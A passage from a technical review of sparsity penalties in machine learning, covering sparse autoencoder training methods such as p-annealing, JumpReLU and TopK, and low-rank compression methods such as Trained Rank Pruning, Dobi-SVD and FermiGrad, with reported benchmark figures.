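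They tested SAEs on models trained to predict chess and Othello moves, where the researchers know many of the facts that a model should represent, such as "there is a knight on f3". Their coverage score is the average, over these facts, of the F1 score of the latent that best detects each one (1 is perfect). With the same architecture, so that only the penalty and its schedule differed, p-annealing consistently achieved better coverage than l1 and also reduced shrinkage.

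p-annealing also roughly matched the Gated SAE, a design from *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that separates the choice of latents from their values. Gated SAEs need 50% more computation per forward pass. All the methods left much to find: the best coverage of piece positions by any SAE was 0.48 in chess, compared with 0.98 for classifiers trained on the known positions.

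**JumpReLU.** *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) penalises the number of active latents directly. Each latent equals its pre-activation z, the encoder's output before the activation function, if z exceeds that latent's threshold θ, and is zero otherwise. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of an active latent, so it causes no shrinkage.

The difficulty is training θ. On any one input, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the loss, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because a higher threshold switches off latents on a few more inputs. To estimate this effect, the backward pass replaces the derivative of the count with respect to θ by a surrogate:

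−1/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise.

The reconstruction term has a similar surrogate, multiplied by θ. For a single isolated latent, the average gradient is zero at θ = √λ, where switching the latent off increases the error by as much as it reduces the penalty. This is again hard thresholding, with a learned threshold.

The bandwidth ε acts as the smoothing parameter. If few pre-activations fall inside the window, the gradient is noisy. A window ten times wider catches about ten times as many, each with a tenth of the weight. This reduces the noise but biases the estimate, because the window includes inputs farther from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used ε = 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of one. Unlike a smoothed penalty, the surrogate changes only the gradient, not the loss.

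TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero (*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, 2025). BatchTopK keeps the b·k largest across a batch of b inputs, so complex inputs can use more latents than simple ones. After training, BatchTopK replaces this selection with a single threshold for all latents. Neither method needs a sparsity penalty, and k fixes L0 in advance.

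### Dead latents and very frequent ones

A ReLU passes no gradient to a latent on inputs where the latent is inactive. If the latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, the latent is dead, and neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty can reactivate it. This state is harder to escape than the lp penalty's local minimum at zero, because the ReLU blocks even a large data gradient.

A new latent that doesn't yet point in a useful direction is especially at risk of being silenced. It reduces the error very little, while the penalty lowers its bias on every input that activates it. Anthropic describes this as a constant struggle even with l1. At p = 0.2 and an activation of 0.001, the penalty's push is 50 times as strong as l1's for the same λ. Adam limits the size of each step, but at Karvonen and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0003, changes in the bias alone could silence a latent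 with activations below 0.003 in about ten steps. Starting at p = 1 gives latents time to become useful before the push on small activations grows. Karvonen and colleagues lower p gradually because training with low powers got stuck in local optima in their early experiments.

A penalty that is flat near zero, such as a smoothed lp penalty with a large ε, leaves many latents slightly active. JumpReLU and TopK instead remove weak activations with a cut-off, but inactive latents still get no gradient from the reconstruction error.

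TopK training therefore usually adds an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), this eliminated almost all dead latents, defined as those inactive for 10 million tokens. Counts from different papers are hard to compare because the definitions differ. For its larger networks, *Superposition disentanglement* counts a latent as dead after 32 inactive training steps of 1,024 inputs each.

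Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B language model. At equal L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's performance at least as well as TopK and better than Gated SAEs. JumpReLU and TopK had few dead latents, while the original Gated SAEs had around 40% in one layer, even though training periodically reset their dead latents.

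JumpReLU and TopK also had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, although these never exceeded 0.06% of the total. Anthropic found the same side effect with tanh. All three methods put little or no pressure on strong activations, so this pressure may help prevent very frequent latents. But the explanation can't be that simple, because Anthropic could not remove these latents by strengthening the tanh penalty. The Gemma comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this pressure, since the activation functions and auxiliary losses also differed. Human raters found random latents from all three designs in that comparison about equally interpretable.

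### What recent work uses

By 2025, thresholds and top-k selection had largely replaced the plain l1 penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) treat JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) include l1 among their five variants but use TopK for their main runs.

The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines JumpReLU with the penalty λ·Σ tanh(4·f_i·‖d_i‖), where f_i is the latent's activation and d_i is its decoder column. Because the penalty includes the column's length, that length doesn't have to be fixed at one. The sparsity gradient trains all parameters, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues use it to train only the thresholds. Anthropic also adds a small loss that raises the pre-activations of inactive latents, and found it extremely helpful against dead latents. Anthropic did not report whether this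 recipe also produced the very frequently active latents seen in its earlier tanh experiments.

This recipe uses a bandwidth of 2 for activation vectors with an average length of √d. In a model with d = 2,304, that corresponds to about 0.04 on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' scale, roughly 40 times the bandwidth they use. Copying a bandwidth without the matching normalisation could therefore leave most thresholds with almost no gradient.

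### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns wrong features. They generated data from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixed. Researchers nevertheless often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as if any L0 were acceptable.

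At an L0 of 5, the mixed SAE nevertheless had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88). On a plot of error against sparsity, the correct SAE would therefore look worse than the mixed one.

The proof considers an input with more features than the SAE is allowed to use. Suppose latent i is active and feature j is present but has no active latent. Turning latent i slightly toward feature j lets the SAE reconstruct some of feature j. This lowers the error on that input in proportion to the size of the turn, while the error on other inputs rises in proportion to its square. A small enough turn therefore always lowers the average error, so the correct features are not a local minimum. In a smaller test, training moved away from the correct features even when it started at them.

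The theorem assumes an SAE without biases and predicts mixing whenever two features occur together. In the experiments, which used biases, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so that only the part that varies with other features is left to mix. This would explain both results. The theorem also applies to a TopK SAE with k equal to the true average number of features per input, if some inputs contain more than k. BatchTopK is less affected because it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

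Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still recovered the correct features, but starting at 2 and raising it did not.

In a real model, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns, which rises when latents share the same mixed-in features. On the small language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that detect known concepts from a few latents also performed best on SAEs with an L0 near 200. Most openly available SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. The measure often has a broad minimum, so it is better for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one.

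JumpReLU handled a high L0 better than BatchTopK, possibly because each latent has its own threshold. In the toy data, JumpReLU's L0 also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of λ. But the methods differ in both loss and activation function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

Comparing methods at the same L0 doesn't fully solve this problem. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight types of SAE on an Othello model at a shared L0 of about 219, the average of the values at which each type scored best. This is fairer than comparing them at unrelated L0 values, but it still favors types whose best L0 is close to 219.

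### Merged and absorbed features

An SAE can also learn the wrong features because it has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features. They trace this to the reconstruction loss, so changing the sparsity penalty alone would not prevent it.

Feature absorption, by contrast, comes from the pressure toward sparsity. Suppose one latent detects words that start with L and another detects the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but if the "lion" latent's direction also includes the starts-with-L feature, the general latent can stay off. The general latent then looks like a detector for words that start with L, but with unexplained gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports such gaps in SAEs trained on language models. In *Toy Models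 of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, absorption between features that only sometimes occur together depended on the strength of the penalty.

A simple calculation suggests that the penalty's shape matters too. When two perpendicular features of strength 1 each have their own latent, the total penalty is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a value of √2, which gives a penalty of 1.41 at p = 1, 1.07 at p = 0.2, and 1 if the penalty counts active latents. Merging therefore lowers the penalty by 29% at p = 1, 46% at p = 0.2, and 50% with a count. The methods that reduce shrinkage most may also encourage absorption more.

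Paulo and Belrose cite a related result from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace a general one, was more common in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs. This fits the calculation, but the SAEs differed in activation function as well as in the sparsity term.

### Different features from different seeds

The low overlap between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found also depends on the training method. On GPT-2, standard and Gated SAEs trained with l1 shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. The l1 penalty may make the learned features less dependent on initialization, but TopK also selects latents differently, which could explain the gap. Among TopK SAEs, overlap was lower when k was larger. Raising L0 to avoid mixed features may therefore make the features less reproducible.

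Training with more seeds continued to produce new features. Among nine TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that a latent in their GPT-2 runs reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Latents that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did. Explanations of the unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

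Removing unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same reconstruction score but differ in many rare features. Measuring how a new penalty changes the features requires comparing the latents themselves, with the differences between seeds under the old penalty as a baseline.

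## Compression: which weights and ranks are removed

Compression deletes the weights or singular values that training has made small. Many training methods leave small values instead of exact zeros, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Outmezguine and Levi define sparsity as the share of weights that are exactly zero, but even they count every weight below 10^−13 as zero.

### Counting ranks

Suppose a trained matrix has the singular values 3, 1, 0.1, 0.003 and 0.00002. Its reported rank can be anything from one to five:

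| Rule | Setting | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: keep values above a fixed size | 0.000001 | 5 |
| Absolute | 0.001 | 4 |
| Absolute | 0.01 | 3 |
| Relative: keep values above a share of the largest | 0.01% | 4 |
| Relative | 10% | 2 |
| Energy: keep the fewest values that hold a share of the summed squares | 99.99% | 3 |
| Energy | 99% | 2 |
| Energy | 80% | 1 |

Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) recall in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* that the squared error of the best rank-k approximation is the sum of the discarded squared singular values. Keeping 99% of the energy therefore allows an error of up to 10% of the matrix's Frobenius norm. If the code doesn't square the singular values, the same 99% threshold gives rank 3 instead of 2.

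Dividing the whole matrix by ten lowers its rank under the absolute threshold of 0.001 from four to three, but doesn't change its rank under the relative and energy rules. Scaling individual rows or columns can change the rank under all three rules. Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026) learn such scalings for language models in *SigmaScale* and find that they lower the effective rank, an entropy-based measure of how many singular values matter. Scaling can't change the exact rank if every factor is nonzero.

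Lowering a matrix's rank doesn't always save memory. Factoring an m × n matrix at rank r produces two factors with r(m + n) numbers in total, so a 4096 × 4096 matrix shrinks only if r is below 2,048. At rank 3,000, the factors take 46% more space than the original. *FermiGrad-SVD* (Rausch, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this overhead by storing r of the matrix's columns and expressing the others as combinations of them. This method stores r(m + n − r) numbers and loses no accuracy, but it runs more slowly than the plain factors.

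### Trained Rank Pruning

Truncating a network after training can greatly reduce its accuracy because small errors in its layers add up. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Trained Rank Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, therefore truncate repeatedly during training. Every m steps, their method computes the SVD of each layer's weights and zeroes as many of the smallest singular values as possible while keeping the sum of their squares to at most a fraction e of the sum for all singular values. Training then continues from the truncated matrices, whose rank can grow again until the next truncation.

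With e = 0.01, the matrix above keeps only the singular values 3 and 1. If those two don't change, a removed direction's singular value has to grow from zero to about 0.32 before the next truncation, or the method removes the direction again.

The method can also add a nuclear-norm penalty. For a matrix of rank r, it builds the penalty's subgradient (a substitute for the gradient at a kink) from only the first r columns of U and V, because the remaining columns correspond to zero singular values and are arbitrary. Each step then lowers the first r singular values by αλ and leaves the others at zero.

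In floating-point arithmetic, r depends on the threshold above which a singular value counts as nonzero. At a threshold of 0.01, the penalty does not act on 0.003 and 0.00002. At 10^−6 it acts on all five values, and with αλ = 0.0001 it pushes the smallest from 0.00002 past zero to −0.00008. The next SVD returns this as 0.00008 with one singular vector reversed. With p = 0.5 in place of the nuclear norm, the step would overshoot zero much further, because the slope at 0.00002 is 112 instead of 1.

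The penalty also changes which singular values the truncation removes. Suppose the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.4. The smallest holds 1.6% of the energy, so it survives truncation at e = 0.01. After the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each value, the smallest holds 0.97%, and the next truncation removes it.

On ImageNet, an uncompressed ResNet-18 classified 69.10% of images correctly. Repeated truncation gave 65.46% at 1.81 times the speed, and adding the penalty gave 65.39% at 2.23 times. An earlier method that decomposes the network after training reached 63.1% at 1.41 times. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the speed-up from 2.31 to 4.48 times but lowered accuracy from 92.77% to 91.85%. The penalty mainly removed more ranks. The experiments didn't test powers below one.

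### Learning where to cut a language model

Language models perform very badly when their weights are truncated directly. In *Dobi-SVD*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) cut LLaMA-7B to 80% of its parameters this way, and its perplexity rose from 5.68 to about 20,000. When they truncated the layers' outputs to the same ranks instead, perplexity rose only to 6.36. However, 6.36 understates the perplexity of a stored model, because each batch of text used its own singular vectors.

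Dobi-SVD learns how many singular values to keep for each weight matrix. It computes the SVD of the layer's output and multiplies the i-th singular value by

½·tanh(β(k − i)) + ½,

which is close to 1 when i is below k and close to 0 when i is above it. Training adjusts only the 224 cut-offs k, using the prediction loss plus a penalty for missing the target size. The method then looks for one set of directions that suits all batches and builds fixed low-rank weights from it.

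Changing the cut-off in an early layer changes the outputs of later layers and the singular vectors of those outputs, so the gradient passes through the spectral-gap term. In exact arithmetic, most of this term cancels. The factor (h(s_i) − h(s_j))/(s_i − s_j), from the section on differentiating singular values, is 1 if both singular values are kept in full and 0 if both are dropped. It is large only when two close values are on opposite sides of the cut-off. For example, it is 1,001 if 1.001 is kept and 1 is dropped.

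Dobi-SVD differentiates U and V separately instead of using this cancellation, and it stabilises the gap terms. When both singular values are near zero, it replaces the gap term with 10^−10. When they are close together, it uses a ten-term Taylor series. For singular values of 1.001 and 1, the series gives about 10 instead of 500.

The resulting perplexities for LLaMA-7B on WikiText-2, the text collection that also supplied the training samples, were:

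| Share of original size | Same rank share in every matrix | Learned ranks | Learned ranks, partly 8-bit storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.87 | 8.54 | 6.08 |
| 60% | 14.96 | 13.54 | 8.12 |
| 40% | 58.02 | 46.18 | 9.95 |

Most of the improvement comes from the 8-bit storage, which lets a square matrix keep twice as many singular values in the same space. The abstract gives 9.07 for the last entry, but the detailed results give 9.95. With this storage, average accuracy on seven reasoning tests fell from 52% to 50%, 47% and 40% at the three sizes.

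The learned ranks are also tuned to the training text. On C4, a different text collection, they did worse than uniform ranks at 40% size, with a perplexity of 190.62 against 145.41. Dobi-SVD cut later layers more heavily than earlier ones and kept more ranks in the matrices that end each feed-forward block. In LLaMA-2-7B at 40% size, adding only 50 ranks to each of five matrices and taking 50 from each of five others raised perplexity by 29%.

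Parkina and colleagues came closest to an ablation of the stabiliser. They replaced the Taylor series with their own rule, in which ε limits the gap term, and left out the 8-bit storage and the weight update. At 40% of its original size, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 13.34 with the Taylor series. With their rule, it had 12.54 at ε = 0.1, 11.40 at ε = 1 and 13.25 at ε = 10. At 60% and 80% size, no setting changed perplexity by more than 0.14.

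The stabiliser can therefore affect which ranks remain after heavy compression, but the choice of ε mattered almost as much as the choice of rule. The results include no error estimates and no run without a stabiliser. At the best setting, ε = 1, the rule shrinks the term for a gap of 0.1 about a hundredfold, so the improvement can't come from accurate gradients for close pairs.

### Methods that avoid differentiating the SVD

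Several later methods avoid the problem. FermiGrad, the rank-selection step in FermiGrad-SVD, computes each layer's low-rank factors once and trains only a smooth gate between them. For a matrix with 4,096 singular values, the gate's transition is about 41 positions wide, compared with about 0.05 positions for Dobi-SVD's published gate, which uses β = 10. Dobi-SVD's transition is so narrow that almost all of the direct gradient for a cut-off comes from the singular value nearest to it.

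Rausch and colleagues tested FermiGrad on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which before compression scores 67.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They kept 80% of the parameters and used MMLU training questions as the calibration data (the sample text used to judge which directions matter). The compressed model scored 45.4% with uniform ranks, 48.7% with ranks chosen by testing each layer separately, and 54.2% with FermiGrad.

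The calibration data strongly affected which abilities the compressed models kept. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 75.9%. The FermiGrad model calibrated on MMLU questions scored 0.3%, and one calibrated on Tulu, a general instruction data set, scored 18.3%. A version with ranks trained on science questions still scored 65.5% on MMLU, but fell from 59.1% to 31.9% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning where guessing gives about 25%.

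*Zero Sum SVD* (2026) chooses ranks without training them. It estimates how removing each singular component would change the loss, then removes components across the whole model while keeping the sum of the predicted changes near zero. *Complete-SVD* (2026) weights each layer's approximation error by its effect on the model's predictions and truncates with a closed-form formula.

In *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026) choose which components to keep separately for each prompt. This raised average accuracy by up to 10% on LLaMA-7B at a compression ratio of 0.6, which suggests that some components matter only for certain inputs. Removing the same components for every prompt discards these if they contribute little on average.

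### One penalty weight, different layers

An lp penalty applies the same absolute scale to every weight. For example, with p = 0.5, λ = 0.001 and a data loss of ½(x − t)^2 for each weight x, the best value of x is zero whenever |t| is below 0.015. If the values of t in a layer follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the penalty removes 12% of the weights. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it removes 87%.

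This assumes that the loss is equally sensitive to both layers. Often a layer has small weights only because the next layer has large ones. In a ReLU network, dividing one layer's weights by ten and multiplying the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged, but makes the loss's curvature 100 times larger for the small weights and 100 times smaller for the large ones. If both layers started with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shares removed become:

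| Rule | Layer with standard deviation 0.01 | Layer with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best solution under the penalty | 5.5% | 25% |
| Deleting every weight below 0.01 | 68% | 0.8% |

The penalty now favors keeping the small weights, because they add less to the penalty and matter just as much. A global cut-off by size after training removes the small weights, so it can delete many that the penalty would have kept.

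Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026), in *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, remove this freedom to rescale by fixing the length of each neuron's incoming weights at one. They penalise only the length of its outgoing weights and treat one pair of layers at a time. With a single penalty on all layers, they observed that neurons tended to disappear in an avalanche once the penalty began to act. Their method had fewer such collapses and worked over a wider range of λ, with similar accuracy. Their experiments use a group version of the l1 penalty, although the theory also allows nonconvex penalties. Nakhleh and Nowak's path norm is also unaffected by such rescaling.

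### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's input to a standard mean and variance, so multiplying all the weights that feed it by 0.01 leaves the network's output unchanged, except for the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The lp penalty on those weights falls by 99% at p = 1, by 90% at p = 0.5 and by 37% at p = 0.1. Without smoothing, the penalised objective has no minimum with nonzero weights in that layer, because shrinking them further always lowers the objective.

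Shrinking a layer's weights can also make it look sparse. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.8% of them fall below a threshold of 0.001 in magnitude and are counted as zero. After the weights are multiplied by 0.01, 68% fall below it, although the network computes the same function. With a smoothed penalty, weights that shrink below ε also enter the region where the root form no longer favors sparse solutions.

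Training does move in this direction. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), ordinary weight decay shrank two layers with this scale freedom much more than the output layer, which lacks it. Smaller weights receive larger data gradients, which keeps them from shrinking all the way to zero. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, shows that weight decay in networks with this freedom changes the effective learning rate and doesn't regularise the function. In an experiment in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), weights trained without decay grew, which cut the effective learning rate tenfold over 50 epochs. An lp penalty can also change accuracy through the effective learning rate, without removing anything useless.

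One remedy is a penalty that does not depend on scale. *DeepHoyer* (2019) builds on the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the square root of the sum of squares, which is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.5, 0.5), however much either vector is scaled. *Learning Low-rank Deep Neural Networks via Singular Vector Orthogonality Regularization* (2020) applies a penalty of this kind to singular values. The gradient of such a penalty grows as the weights shrink, like that of the Frobenius-normalised penalty in the section on parameter decomposition. For counting alone, dividing each neuron's weights by their length before applying the threshold is enough.

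### Evidence on which weights survive

No published study appears to have trained the same network with an l1 penalty and with a penalty whose power is below one, matched the sparsity, and compared the results by layer, by accuracy on rare cases or by the overlap of surviving weights. Kolb and colleagues compared powers by how small a network could get at a given accuracy, which doesn't show whether the same weights survived under each power.

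*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) has the closest comparison of penalties. It trained small networks with an l1 or a nuclear-norm penalty. Both penalties removed a similar number of neurons, but l1 also removed individual connections from the neurons that remained. Randomly deleting the same share of connections could not explain the number of lost neurons. The study counted weights below 0.001 as zero. This threshold corresponds to a clear peak in the weight distribution, which is stable over several orders of magnitude.

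Other studies compare pruning rules instead of penalties. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) reports that its learned choice of weights overlaps strongly with that of another learned method, MaskLLM, and much less with magnitude pruning. Such overlaps should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two random selections each zero a share s of the weights, the number of weights that both keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps, is about (1 − s)/(1 + s), which is 0.33 at 50% sparsity and 0.026 at 95%. At 95% sparsity, *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) measured roughly ten times the chance overlap between networks that started from identical weights but whose training examples were selected differently.

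*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language models before and after pruning. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0% of the features in the rarest fifth still had a match, compared with 14.6% in the most frequent fifth. However, a surviving feature doesn't guarantee correct answers on the inputs that need it. The study tested magnitude pruning and Wanda, which also takes activations into account, so it doesn't establish whether an lp penalty would preserve the same features.
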